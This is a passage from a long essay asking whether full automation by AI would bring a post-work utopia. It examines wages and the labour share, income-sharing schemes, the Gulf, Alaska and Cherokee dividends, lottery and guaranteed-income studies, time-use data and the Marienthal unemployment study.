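In the same interview, Trammell replied by imagining an economist in medieval Mongolia, who might have predicted that people would spend all their money on singers once horses, yoghurt and yurts became plentiful. People instead found thousands of other things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Patel also objected that people who sell services to one another still have to buy food and medicine from the owners of machines, and that the money comes back only if the owners, or a government that taxes them, spend it on human services. So the relational sector could employ nearly everyone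 and still leave them dependent on rich people's tastes. Imas accepts that the labour share may shrink, but he does not expect it to vanish.

There is better evidence that a falling labour share need not hurt workers at first. A worker's average pay is the labour share multiplied by output per worker, so if the share falls from 60 to 50 per cent while output per worker doubles from $100,000 to $200,000, average pay rises from $60,000 to $100,000. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the falling labour share accounted for 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries the share is still above the level at which wages would be highest, so further automation could still raise wages there. But they prove that once the share is below that level,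 more automation lowers wages.

How widely the abundance is shared therefore depends largely on whether any essential work still needs people. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare the two cases in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. If some essential tasks still need people, human labour becomes the scarce input, and inequality rises for a while before falling back towards its old level. If machines can do every essential task, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of physical capital such as chips and robots. No economy has come near that point. Imas said in June 2026 that any effect of AI on American employment was hard to see. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) considers three scenarios to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth and hardly changes unemployment.

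### Ways of sharing

If the pessimists are right about wages, people will need an income that does not come from selling their labour. The main proposals are a universal income, a share in the ownership of capital, and a guaranteed job. People usually compare them by cost, but what each would let recipients refuse and how much control it would give them are at least as important.

A universal income gives people the most freedom to refuse. Somebody with enough to live on can turn down a bad job or leave a bad marriage. But recipients control the payment only as voters. Imas told Patel that people who could no longer earn would be "at the mercy of the elected official for basic needs". The amount is also uncertain. According to *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025), AI would have to become five to six times as productive as existing automation before its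 profits could pay for a basic income worth 11 per cent of national output without new taxes. In the United States that is about $10,000 a year for each person, less than the high income Musk promises. Raising the public's share of AI profits from 15 per cent to about 33 per cent would halve the productivity required.

A fixed $10,000 payment would also matter less as everyone else grew richer. Growiec and colleagues recommend tying the payment to total capital income, but expect capital owners to lobby against this.

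Universal basic capital would give everyone shares in companies instead. Imas prefers this because shareholders have property rights, so a new government would have to confiscate the shares rather than merely stop payments. The shares would also grow with the economy. But it is hard to choose which shares to give people, since today's leading AI company may fail while some unknown robotics firm takes over its business. People in trouble, such as a parent with a sick child, would also sell their shares to billionaires if they could, and ownership would soon be as concentrated as before. Growiec and colleagues therefore want the shares to be non-transferable, which protects the holders' income by taking away some of the control that ownership normally brings. A state fund that owns the shares and pays everyone a dividend would leave citizens with even less control, because they could influence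 the fund only through politics.

Unlike a payment, a guaranteed job provides company and a structured day, but workers lose the income if they refuse the work. They also have little bargaining power, because a strike achieves little if the work exists mainly to employ them. Rubbish collectors have more because rubbish piles up when they strike.

Such jobs can still do people a lot of good. During the Great Depression, the Civilian Conservation Corps put young American men to work on forests and parks. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a Google DeepMind review (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), cites a study which found that taking part lengthened the men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent. But the men earned the extra money later, when the economy needed their labour again.

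All these schemes need money, and governments now raise most of theirs by taxing work. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that this revenue may shrink just when more people need help. Governments would have to tax capital instead, and capital can move abroad. Trammell gives the example of an investor with equal amounts in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, it takes nearly a decade before the low-tax country holds twice as much of the investor's capital as the other. At 100 per cent, which he thinks possible under full automation, it takes less than a year. He concludes that countries would have to agree on a tax, and he is not very hopeful that they will.

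Three communities already share wealth that most of their members did not earn by working. None of them is automated, and each shares its wealth differently.

### The Gulf states

Before oil prices collapsed in 2014, the Gulf monarchies came close to guaranteeing their citizens a job. In 2001 most of them employed more than 60 per cent of working nationals in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. Chan and colleagues report that these jobs offered more security, better pay and lighter workloads than private firms. Many young people preferred to stay unemployed until a public job opened up.

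Public employees in Arab countries report more happiness and life satisfaction than private employees, which shows that people can live contentedly on state jobs that an ordinary market would not have created. Whether they need the job itself is unknown, because nobody has compared them with similar people who received the same money for doing nothing. Good pay and short hours might explain the whole difference between public and private employees.

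Chan and colleagues also describe what happened when the money ran short. Governments tried to move nationals into private employment, but many would not accept the wages firms offered. When states cut subsidies on necessities, people protested, and the authorities often repressed the protests. Citizens had received a generous share without much say over it, so they had few peaceful ways to defend it.

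The Gulf states also differ from an automated society because people do the work there. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, nationals are only about a tenth of the population. Migrants, many of them from South Asia, build the towers, drive the taxis and look after the children. Under the *kafala* sponsorship system, a migrant's right to stay in the country has traditionally depended on one employer. Several states have loosened the rules, but migrants still have little power to bargain and almost no prospect of becoming citizens and sharing in the oil wealth.

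Robots could take over the migrants' work and end that exploitation, but the migrants would then lose the wages that support their families in Nepal or Bangladesh. A Gulf dividend for nationals would not reach them. Trammell points out that poor countries have caught up with rich ones mostly by making better use of their underused labour, which would no longer be possible if labour were worth little. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek calls the challenge "most severe" for global income distribution.

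### Alaska

Alaska began putting part of its oil revenue into a state-owned investment fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund, after a vote in 1976. Since 1982 the state has paid a yearly dividend to nearly everyone who has lived there for a full calendar year, including children. The payment is usually between $1,000 and $2,000, and people can spend it as they like.

Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu, in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), tested whether the dividend led Alaskans to work less. Because the whole state gets the dividend, they could not compare Alaskans who received it with Alaskans who didn't. They instead compared Alaska over the following decades with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had closely followed Alaska's before 1982. They found no effect on overall employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points, or about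 17 per cent.

One explanation they offer is that some people did cut their hours, but everyone's spending created enough new jobs in shops and restaurants to make up for it. Unlike most cash trials, the dividend is permanent and goes to a whole population, so the study can capture this effect on the local economy. A small income that people can count on evidently does not make a society stop working. But nobody can live on $2,000 a year, so we can't tell from Alaska what an income large enough to replace a wage would do.

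Alaska's dividend has been easy to cut. In 2016, after oil revenue fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for it, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly twice that. The state supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal, but the legislature decides each year how much to pay out. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000, the same as in 1982 before adjusting for inflation, although the fund held about $80 billion, or well over $100,000 per resident. Most of what the state withdraws from the fund now pays for public services, so Alaskans still benefit from that money but cannot decide individually how to spend it.

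### The Eastern Band of Cherokee

The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, a tribe in North Carolina, opened a casino in the 1990s and decided to distribute half the profits equally among its members. The other half pays for tribal government and services. In the early years, adults received an average of about $4,000 a year, whether or not they worked, and the tribe held children's payments in trust until they grew up.

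Researchers on the Great Smoky Mountains Study were already interviewing the area's children every year about their mental health. The study had begun in 1993 with 1,420 children aged 9 to 13, about a quarter of them American Indian. In *Relationships Between Poverty and Psychopathology* (2003), Jane Costello and colleagues used the payments as a natural experiment, because the payments raised the incomes of Cherokee families but not those of their neighbours. The extra income lifted 14 per cent of the Cherokee families out of poverty, while 53 per cent remained poor and 32 per cent had never been poor.

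Before the casino opened, children in the families that later escaped poverty had an average of 4.28 psychiatric symptoms, about as many as those who stayed poor (4.38) and far more than those who were never poor (2.75). Afterwards, their symptoms fell to the level of the never-poor children, while symptoms among those who stayed poor remained high. Behavioural problems such as aggression and defiance decreased, but anxiety and depression did not change. Better parental supervision seemed to account for about three-quarters of the effect.

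Families who escaped poverty may have differed from those who did not, which weakens this comparison. Randall Akee and colleagues, in *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes* (2010), avoided much of that problem by comparing age groups. The youngest children lived at home for several years while their parents received payments, but the oldest had nearly grown up when the money began. The researchers also compared non-Indian children of the same ages to account for other changes over time. The parents did not work less, and in the poorest households an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of education by age 21 and made children about 22 per cent less likely to commit a minor crime at 16 or 17.

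This is the strongest evidence from the three communities that money given without a work requirement can improve lives. But it concerns relieving poverty in families that still worked, so it doesn't show how children fare when none of the adults around them has a job. A later study also found more accidental deaths among tribal members in the months when large payments arrived, which is a reason to pay people smaller amounts more often.

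The Cherokee also have some control over their payments, which Gulf nationals lack and Alaskans have only through their state government. The tribe owns the casino, and members elect the council that decides how to divide the profits, so the payments don't depend on outsiders' willingness to share. But the money comes from visiting gamblers, and a rival casino nearby could reduce everyone's cheque.

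### Whether people nobody needs can defend their share

The most serious worry is that workers won a share of wealth in the past because others needed them. They could strike, they paid taxes, and they filled the armies. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that democracy spread partly because industrialisation gave economic power to many workers who could organise. If that is right, people whose labour is worthless may lose their political power as well. "Today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse," Restrepo writes, but in a fully automated economy nobody would notice. Garrido-Merchán (2026) adds in *Anarchist Automation* that owners who need no workers have less reason to feel obliged to the population, and that a government with a robot army would not need its citizens' cooperation even to stay in power.

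Financial dependence within marriage carries a similar risk on a smaller scale. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that women with their own income find it easier to leave unhappy marriages. They also report that after a divorce past age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and men's by 21 per cent, largely because the women gave up earnings to raise children. Even a generous arrangement that serves both sides well for decades can leave the dependent side much worse off when it ends.

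Trammell doubts that the loss of bargaining power would doom democracy. As long as democracy lasts, he argues, full automation should make redistribution easier, because governments would no longer need to encourage hard work by letting people keep large rewards, and voters find inherited fortunes harder to justify than earned ones. Pensioners offer some support for this, since they do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. But pensioners live among workers who love them and expect to be old themselves, while the owners of an automated economy would have no such reason to identify with everyone else.

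Trammell's bolder reply is that people can have power because they can disrupt things, even if production does not require them. He compares the loss of economic power to the loss of exercise when work stopped being physical. People went to the gym to keep fit rather than back to the fields, and a society might similarly find deliberate ways to keep power widely spread. The general point is sensible, but his example of disruptive power is the threat to release an engineered virus. A share of the abundance that people can defend only by threatening mass murder is not secure, and the state would have strong reason to disarm them.

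Owning capital and being able to switch providers look like better protection. Trammell wants governments to redistribute capital, not just the income from it, so that control stays dispersed. Garrido-Merchán proposes that people should always have at least two independent providers of essentials such as energy and communications, and that no provider should be able to withhold the data or equipment people need to switch. Someone who can switch does not have to rely on one provider's goodwill. But Garrido-Merchán does not explain how a society would adopt these rules, and both property and the right to switch depend on courts that the powerful obey.

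A constitutional right to a dividend, or a broad distribution of shares, would be much easier to win while employers still need workers and governments still need their taxes. Under Musk's promise, the machines would come first and the income later, so people would have to negotiate for their share after losing most of their bargaining power.

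## What people do when they no longer need to earn

If the owners of the machines do share, and everyone has a secure income without working for it, the utopian case depends on its third premise, that people freed from want turn to higher pursuits. The relevant evidence covers whether people stop earning once they can afford to, and how those who stop spend their time.

### What would count as a higher pursuit

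Aristotle thought people work to have leisure. He distinguished leisure from amusement, which he saw as rest that prepares people for more work. Leisure was for music, philosophy and civic life, and people needed an education to use it well. Slaves did much of the work that made this leisure possible. He wrote in the *Politics* that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

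John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that one pleasure is higher than another if nearly everyone who knows both prefers it and would not trade it for any amount of the other. He knew that people who can enjoy poetry often spend the evening on something easier. His explanation was that the capacity for higher pleasures is "a very tender plant" in most people and dies if their jobs and company give them no chance to use it. If he was right, shorter hours and easier jobs should gradually change what people choose to do.

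A strict test of the premise would count only chosen striving, such as composing music, Marx's example. A looser test would also count friendship, reading and looking after other people, which can take less effort but which most defenders of leisure have admired. Watching television for most of the day fails both tests. Video games are harder to classify because people play them for an hour's amusement but also practise for months to beat a record, which is striving.

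People who came into money or free time by chance are better evidence than people with free time who paint or study, because the latter might have done so anyway.

### Working hours since 1930

In 1930, Keynes suggested in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* that by about 2030 fifteen hours of work a week would be enough to keep most people contented. *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) reports that the average full-time American week had fallen from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. It fell to just under 39 hours by 1970, then stopped falling. In 2012 it was 38.5 hours, the same as in 1980, although American output per head was on course to rise eightfold, the top of the range Keynes had predicted.

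More recent figures also include part-time workers and count hours over a whole year. Keynes's fifteen-hour week would come to 780 hours a year. JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), which collects OECD estimates, shows that American workers averaged 1,882 hours in 1985 and 1,796 in 2024. Over the same period, the average fell from 1,666 to 1,331 in Germany and from 2,093 to 1,617 in Japan. If hours kept falling at their average pace since 1985, Germany would reach 780 in the late 2080s, and the United States would take about another 460 years. Part of the German decline comes from more people taking part-time jobs.

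Hours per worker also leave out the extra years that people now spend in education and retirement. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) found that Americans aged 15 and over worked an average of 3.0 hours a day in 2025, including weekends and people without jobs. That is 21 hours a week, much closer to Keynes's fifteen than a full-time week is. But Keynes wanted the remaining work spread evenly, whereas Americans do most of it in the middle of life.

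Friedman rejects several explanations for the halt because of their timing. Customs about work may be slow to change, but the week had still shrunk by 30 hours before 1970. Jobs have become much less unpleasant, since nearly half of American workers farmed in 1870 and more than a third are now professionals or managers. But that shift was well under way long before the week stopped shrinking. Friedman gives most weight to inequality. The median family's income grew by 2.8 per cent a year between 1947 and 1973, but by only 0.3 per cent a year from then until 2012. Most families therefore never received the riches that Keynes expected would lead them to work less.

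The timing fits, but if this were the whole explanation, Americans who did get rich would have cut their hours, and there is little sign that they have much more free time. Full-time employees in the top quarter of earners had 3.7 hours of leisure a day in 2025, compared with 4.2 for those in the bottom quarter. Some people are in the top quarter because they work longer, but top earners could also most easily afford to work less.

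### A model of work and leisure

Economists' standard model of work shows why people who grow richer through higher wages may not work any less. A person has T hours a week to divide between work and leisure. Each hour of work pays a wage w, and the person also has unearned income n. They choose the hours that maximise

ln c + b ln l

where c is consumption, l is leisure and b measures how much they care about leisure. The logarithm, ln, means that each further dollar matters less. Going from $20,000 to $40,000 a year adds as much satisfaction as going from $40,000 to $80,000.

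Someone who works h hours can consume wh + n and has T − h hours of leisure. At the best choice, the last hour of work adds as much satisfaction through consumption as it takes away through lost leisure, which means that w/c = b/l. Substituting for c and l gives

h = (T − bn/w) / (1 + b)

If T is 100 and b is 1.5, a person with no unearned income works 40 hours a week at any wage. A pay rise makes an hour of work more rewarding, but it also makes the person richer and so less in need of another dollar. In this model, the two effects cancel exactly.

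Unearned income makes a person richer without making work more rewarding, so it reduces the hours they work. The person works 28 hours if their unearned income equals half their old full-time pay, and 16 hours if it equals all of it. They stop working once it reaches about 1.67 times the old pay. If automation also pushes wages down, they stop at a lower unearned income, which is about 83 per cent of the old pay if the wage halves.

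Most people in rich countries got richer through wages, whereas Musk's universal high income would be unearned. The fact that people still work more than the fifteen hours a week Keynes predicted is therefore weak evidence that they would keep working if they received such an income.

The formula does not explain why hours fell so far before 1970, when wages were rising too. But suppose people need a minimum income s before anything else, so that they maximise ln (c − s) + b ln l. With no unearned income they then work (T + bs/w) / (1 + b) hours. If the minimum costs 48 hours' pay, they work 69 hours a week, as Americans did in 1830. If wages rise fourfold, roughly as American output per head did over the next century, the minimum costs only 12 hours' pay and they work 47 hours, as in 1930. Another fourfold rise shortens the week only to 42 hours. The figure of 48 was chosen to fit 1830,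 but the later results follow from it. If something like this happened, hours fell because people were escaping poverty, and Keynes was wrong to expect the fall to continue indefinitely.

The model leaves out the value of the work itself. It treats work only as lost leisure, so a surgeon and someone who scrubs fryers differ only in their wage. It also treats all leisure alike, whether a person practises the violin or watches television. So even if the model correctly predicts how much people will work, it cannot show whether they will turn to higher pursuits.

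### Lottery winners

A lottery prize is close to a random gift of unearned income. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues followed about 200,000 Swedish lottery players aged 21 to 64. They compared players who had the same chance of winning a given prize, for example because they held the same number of tickets in the same draw, so only luck determined which of them won.

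A lottery prize of one million kronor (then worth about $140,000, or nearly six years of a typical Swede's disposable income) reduced winners' yearly earnings by 5.5 per cent. Winners worked 1.3 hours a week less on average, and the share in paid work fell by 2 percentage points. They cut back at once and were still earning less ten years later. They were no more likely than other players to change occupation or employer, and they earned less from self-employment, so the money does not seem to have freed them for more adventurous careers.

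Americans reduce their earnings more after winning the lottery. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records to compare 90,731 people who won at least $30,000 with people who won in later years. The average prize was worth about $8,000 a year over the rest of the winner's life, similar to many basic income proposals. Each extra dollar of unearned income a year reduced household earnings by about 50 cents. The highest-earning quarter of households cut back most, by $3.10 a year for every $100 of new wealth, compared with $1.30 for the lowest-earning quarter.

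With b at 1.5, the model predicts that earnings fall by 60 cents for each dollar won, which fits the United States fairly well but Sweden badly. Cesarini and colleagues estimate that even a 20-year-old Swedish winner gives up only 17 cents of lifetime earnings for each dollar won, and a 60-year-old gives up 4 cents. To produce a response of 17 cents, b would have to be about 0.2, but the model would then predict that Swedes who had won nothing work over 80 hours a week. The model must be leaving out something that keeps Swedish winners in their jobs. They may value the work, or they may find it hard to get employers to agree to shorter hours.

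Few lottery winners stop work entirely. Chan and colleagues report that 85 to 89 per cent kept working in several Swedish and American studies. In one of these studies, the average prize was $7.2 million, and those who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million. They tended to have interesting jobs or to see work as central to who they were. Many Swedish winners took a few weeks of unpaid leave at a time or reduced their hours.

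In *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players about their well-being 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were somewhat more satisfied with their lives, and this effect did not fade. The prizes had much less effect on happiness and mental health. A large unearned income therefore does not seem to spoil people's lives, but most of these winners still had a job, so their answers are poor evidence about living without one.

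### Trials of guaranteed income

Lottery winners chose to play, and they get their money all at once. Guaranteed-income trials avoid both problems by paying randomly chosen people every month.

The largest recent American trial was run by OpenResearch, a non-profit partly funded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. From 2020 to 2023 it gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000 similar people. All of them were between 21 and 40 at the start. Eva Vivalt and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* that the recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and that 2 percentage points fewer of them were in the labour market. They used most of the extra time for leisure. They did not get better jobs and in general did not get more education, although the younger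 ones may have studied a little more.

Elsewhere the effects on work have mostly been small, and not always negative. Philip Robins reviewed four American experiments from 1968 to 1982 and found that a guaranteed income led husbands to work about two weeks less a year and wives about three weeks less. Finland gave 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018 and let them keep it if they found a job. They worked about six days more in the second year than other unemployed people, although a change in the benefit rules that year makes the comparison less reliable. In a German trial, about a hundred people who lived alone received €1,200 a month for three years and kept working about 40 hours a week. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that villagers in Kenya who had been promised a small monthly payment for twelve years worked as much as before, but moved from wage labour into running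 small businesses.

These trials suggest a modest guaranteed income does not make people idle. They also offer little support for the idea that it leads people to higher pursuits, since the Americans who gained free time mostly relaxed. But hardly anyone in a rich country could have lived comfortably on the payments for long, and the recipients knew when the money would stop. Anyone who gave up a career for a three-year payment would have had to find another job when it ended.

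### What workers say they would do

No trial has paid people their full salary for life, so Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, asked workers what they would do if one did. The survey, supported by Google DeepMind, covered 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, of whom 7,106 had jobs. Workers imagined being offered a guaranteed income to leave their job, starting at 60 per cent of their salary and rising in steps of 10 percentage points to 120 per cent. They would keep benefits such as healthcare and pensions.

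A slight majority would leave their jobs if offered 80 per cent of their pay, and about three-quarters would leave for all of it. One in five would stay even if offered 120 per cent. This share was similar for people on low and high incomes, at 21 and 22 per cent. It was higher in India, at 29 per cent, but the Indian sample was online and consisted mostly of graduates in office jobs.

Since 81 per cent of respondents were satisfied with their jobs, many of those who would leave must be satisfied too. Jacobs expresses the income a worker would need to leave as current pay plus the money value of the job's other rewards, minus the value of what life outside the job would offer. By this formula, someone who would leave for 80 per cent of their pay gets something from the job besides money but expects to get more from life outside it.

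If work were only lost leisure, as the simple model assumes, a person with b at 1.5 choosing between a 40-hour job and not working would leave for about 46 per cent of their pay, because (60/100)^1.5 is about 0.46. The median worker in the survey wanted about 80 per cent. The difference, about a third of a salary, may be roughly what the work itself is worth to people, though some of it could reflect distrust of the guarantee or hope of a promotion. Jacobs doubts that promotion explains much, because workers under 30, who have the most pay rises ahead of them, were willing to leave for less than older workers.

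These results may differ from those of the lottery studies, in which only 11 to 15 per cent of winners stopped working, because a lottery winner can keep both the prize and the salary. Jacobs's respondents would have to give up one for the other. A universal income would be more like the lottery, since people could receive it and still earn. Under full automation, however, there might be little left to earn, and the situation would be closer to the one Jacobs's respondents considered, except that people would not get to choose.

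Jacobs also asked how people would spend their time if they lost their job and received a basic income, and let them choose any number of nine activities. The answers depended on what people valued in their work. Among those who cared most about pay, 79 per cent chose leisure such as rest or travel, and only 11 per cent would look for another full-time job. Among those who cared most about purpose, learning or contributing to society, 57 per cent chose volunteering or caring for others. Among those who cared most about status, 55 per cent would start a business or look for other paid work.

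People could tick several activities, so the percentages show what appeals to them rather than how they would spend most of their day. It is also easy for people to say they would volunteer, but only about 5 per cent of Americans did any volunteering on an average day in 2025. Many of the others were at work, so it helps to look at how people spend the free time they already have.

### Where free time goes

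The Bureau of Labor Statistics interviewed about 6,100 Americans in 2025 and asked them about everything they had done the day before. Employed people had 143 minutes more leisure on a weekend day or holiday than on a weekday. People without a job had 149 minutes more leisure a day than people with one. The two differences are almost equal, but people spent the extra time in different ways.

| Activity | Extra minutes for employed people at weekends | Extra minutes a day for people without a job |
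|---|---|---|
| Watching television | 67 | 95 |
| Socialising | 33 | 7 |
| Games and leisure computer use | 11 | 14 |
| Reading | 4 | 13 |
| Relaxing and thinking | 5 | 11 |
| Sport and exercise | 5 | 4 |
| Other leisure, including travel | 18 | 5 |
| Total | 143 | 149 |

People without a job have more leisure than workers, and they spend nearly two-thirds of the extra time watching television and about a ninth on reading and exercise combined. This is discouraging for the premise even on the looser test. But people without a job also differ from workers in other ways. Many are retired, and Americans aged 75 and over watch 4.4 hours of television a day. Others are students or too ill to work. Some are looking after children, which the survey does not count as leisure. Among adults who live with a child under six, those without a job spend 3.3 hours a day caring for children in the household,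 compared with 1.7 for those with a job.

The difference in socialising may matter more than the difference in television viewing. Employed people spend almost a quarter of their extra weekend leisure with others, while people without a job spend about a twentieth of theirs that way. One likely reason is that friends are also free at weekends. Someone with a Tuesday afternoon off has few people to spend it with when everyone else is at work.

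Education makes some difference, as Mill would have expected. Americans over 25 with an advanced degree read for 26 minutes a day, compared with 11 minutes for those who finished only high school. But the people with advanced degrees, who presumably know both pleasures, still watch television for two hours a day. Americans aged 65 to 74, most of whom have stopped working, watch for 4.2 hours a day and read for 28 minutes, which counts against the explanation that people choose television because they are tired after work. Mill could reply that forty years of employment had already destroyed their capacity for higher pleasures. Testing that would require studying people who had never needed to earn.

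Better entertainment can itself draw people away from work, according to *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, a paper that Mark Aguiar, Mark Bils and colleagues first circulated in 2017. Between 2000 and 2015, yearly working hours fell by 12 per cent among American men aged 21 to 30 and by 8 per cent among men aged 31 to 55. The younger men spent most of their additional leisure on video games and other computer use. The economists called these activities leisure luxuries because young men who gain free time spend a disproportionate share of it on them. They estimated that improvements in games and computers accounted for between 38 and 79 per cent of the difference between the two declines.

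In the model above, better games raise b. If b rises from 1.5 to 1.6, the working week falls from 40 hours to 38.5. The economists' range is wide because it is hard to separate men who left work for games from men who played games because they had no work. Young men apparently did not long for higher pursuits. Surveys found that they became happier over those years, relative to older men, even though more of them were jobless and living with their parents.

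### Demanding work that nobody pays for

Some people put great effort into work they do not need to do. Americans over 15 spend an average of only 7 minutes a day volunteering through organisations, but there are about 275 million of them, so this adds up to roughly 12 billion hours a year, as much as nearly 7 million average American workers work.

Amateurs have also made discoveries that professionals missed. Michael Ventris, an architect, deciphered Linear B, the script of Bronze Age Greece, in 1952. In the 1970s Marjorie Rice, a Californian housewife who had studied no mathematics beyond high school, found four new types of pentagon that can tile a floor without gaps. In 2022 David Smith, a retired print technician in Yorkshire, discovered a single shape that covers a plane but can never form a repeating pattern. Mathematicians had been looking for one for decades. Smith had a pension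 and plenty of time to pursue his interest in shapes, which is very much the kind of life the utopians have in mind.

Much of the software that runs the internet is open source, meaning anyone may use and change it for free. Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024) that firms would have to spend $8.8 trillion to replace the open-source software they use. They also found that 5 per cent of the developers created 96 per cent of the value. Many open-source programmers are paid by companies that need the software, and others hope the work will help them get a job, so it is limited evidence of what people would do if they didn't need to earn.

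Such people show that ambitious work does not always need a wage, but there may not be many of them. A society's science and culture could still flourish if one person in a hundred used their freedom as Smith did, since in the United States that would be nearly three million people. But Marx and Keynes hoped that everyone would live better, and the other ninety-nine would gain little purpose from living alongside people like him.

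### From individual gifts to a society where few people work

Almost all this evidence comes from people who received money while nearly everyone around them kept a job. A society where few people worked would differ in ways that could make people strive either more or less than these recipients did.

More people might stop working than the lottery studies suggest. A winner who quits at 45 has to explain it to friends who are still employed, and may lose standing with them. If most of those friends had stopped too, nobody would need an explanation. Employers might also stop offering the option lottery winners seem to like best, keeping their jobs but working somewhat less. Spending by people with new income can create jobs for others, as may have happened in Alaska, but not if machines supply whatever they buy.

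People might also use their time better than the unemployed and retired do now. A choir or a football team needs people who are free at the same hour, so it is easier to organise when nobody has to work. If the weekend figures are a guide, people could have much more company when everyone stops working than when one person stops alone, though they would probably also watch more television.

The biggest gap in the evidence concerns people who grow up without expecting to earn. The American lottery winners were about 46 on average when they won, and the Swedish winners 49. By then they had trained for an occupation and built their habits around it, and many had friends at work. Jacobs found that workers under 30 would, on average, quit in exchange for a smaller share of their pay than workers over 55 would, and suggests that attachment to work may grow the longer people work. If so, people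 who have never had a job might not miss having one.

They might also find it harder to take up anything else difficult. Rice's amateur mathematics drew on what she had learned at school, and Ventris had trained as an architect. Most people now acquire skill and patience partly because they, or their parents, expect to need them for a living. A society without that reason would still have to persuade children to practise scales and learn algebra years before they could tell whether they would enjoy the results.

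## Why losing a job harms people and retiring usually does not

The fourth premise of the utopian case is that people will be better off once they no longer have to work. Two large groups already live without paid work. Unemployed people are usually much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, whereas most retired people are about as satisfied as they were before they retired. So something other than the lack of a job must explain why the unemployed do so much worse.

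### Marienthal in the 1930s

Marienthal is a village south-east of Vienna that grew up around a textile factory. The factory closed in 1929, and two years later only one family in five had a member with regular work. Otto Bauer, the leader of the Austrian Social Democrats, suggested that researchers study the village to settle an argument about whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary, as Marcus recounts in *Austria*. A team under the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld worked there from November 1931 to May 1932, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. To win the villagers' trust, the researchers handed out clothes, held medical consultations and taught dressmaking.

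In *Marienthal*, Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel found that unemployed villagers with almost unlimited free time did less with it than they had before. Library loans fell by 49 per cent between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and acquired more books. Subscriptions to the Social Democrats' serious newspaper fell by 60 per cent, despite a special rate for the unemployed. Subscriptions to a lighter paper with the same politics fell by only 27 per cent, although it cost more than twice as much. The villagers also let weeds take over a park they had once been proud of.

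The men also lost track of time. From a hidden window, the researchers watched people walk along about 300 metres of the main street. Of 68 men, 39 stopped at least three times, but only 3 of 32 women did. Of a hundred men, 88 wore no watch. When the researchers asked the men to write down what they had done each hour, some listed only waking the children or walking a few hundred yards home for a whole hour. One man wrote of his late morning only that "in the meantime midday comes around".

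Jahoda and colleagues described the women as "merely unpaid", because they still had households to run, now on far less money. Many had once done the housework at night after eight hours in the factory, yet they still wanted their factory jobs back. A 29-year-old said she wanted the work for more than the wages, because a person shut up alone at home "isn't really alive". She had plenty to do at home, so she must have missed something that housework did not provide.

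The researchers judged that 23 per cent of families were unbroken, meaning that they still had plans and looked for work. Another 70 per cent were resigned, keeping their homes and children in order but expecting nothing from the future. The remaining 7 per cent had broken down into despair or neglect. There was little sign of revolt, which answered Bauer's question. However, villagers reported one another to the authorities more often for working while on relief, and most of the new accusations were false.

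Money clearly made a difference. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932) reported average monthly incomes of 34 schillings for villagers classed as unbroken, 30 for the resigned and 23 for the broken. But relief payments shrank the longer people were unemployed, so the poorest villagers had probably also been out of work longest, and the figures cannot separate the effect of low income from that of long unemployment.

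Marienthal is good evidence that free time does not automatically lead to reading and politics, even among people who used to enjoy both, but it tells us little about abundance. The average family lived on about a quarter of its former wages, and one boy missed eight days of school because he had no shoes. About sixty people, mostly young and probably among the most energetic, had emigrated before the study. Abundance would remove the poverty, but the study cannot show whether it would also remove the apathy.

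### Jahoda's theory and Fryer's objection

Half a century later, Marie Jahoda, who had written most of the book, had a theory of what the villagers had lost. People take jobs for the pay, which she called the manifest benefit of work. But a job also gives them a structured day, contact with others, status, regular activity and a part in a shared purpose. She called these the latent benefits, because hardly anyone takes a job to get them, and she thought losing them was the main cause of the distress of unemployment.

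The psychologist David Fryer blamed poverty. Someone who doesn't know how they will pay next month's rent cannot plan for next year, and Fryer thought this loss of control caused most of the psychological damage of unemployment. On his view, the men of Marienthal may have stopped wearing watches because they could no longer afford to do anything that started at a fixed time.

If Fryer is right, a secure and generous income for everyone would prevent most of the harm that unemployment does today. Jahoda's theory implies that people would also need another source of the latent benefits of work, because the income would not supply them.

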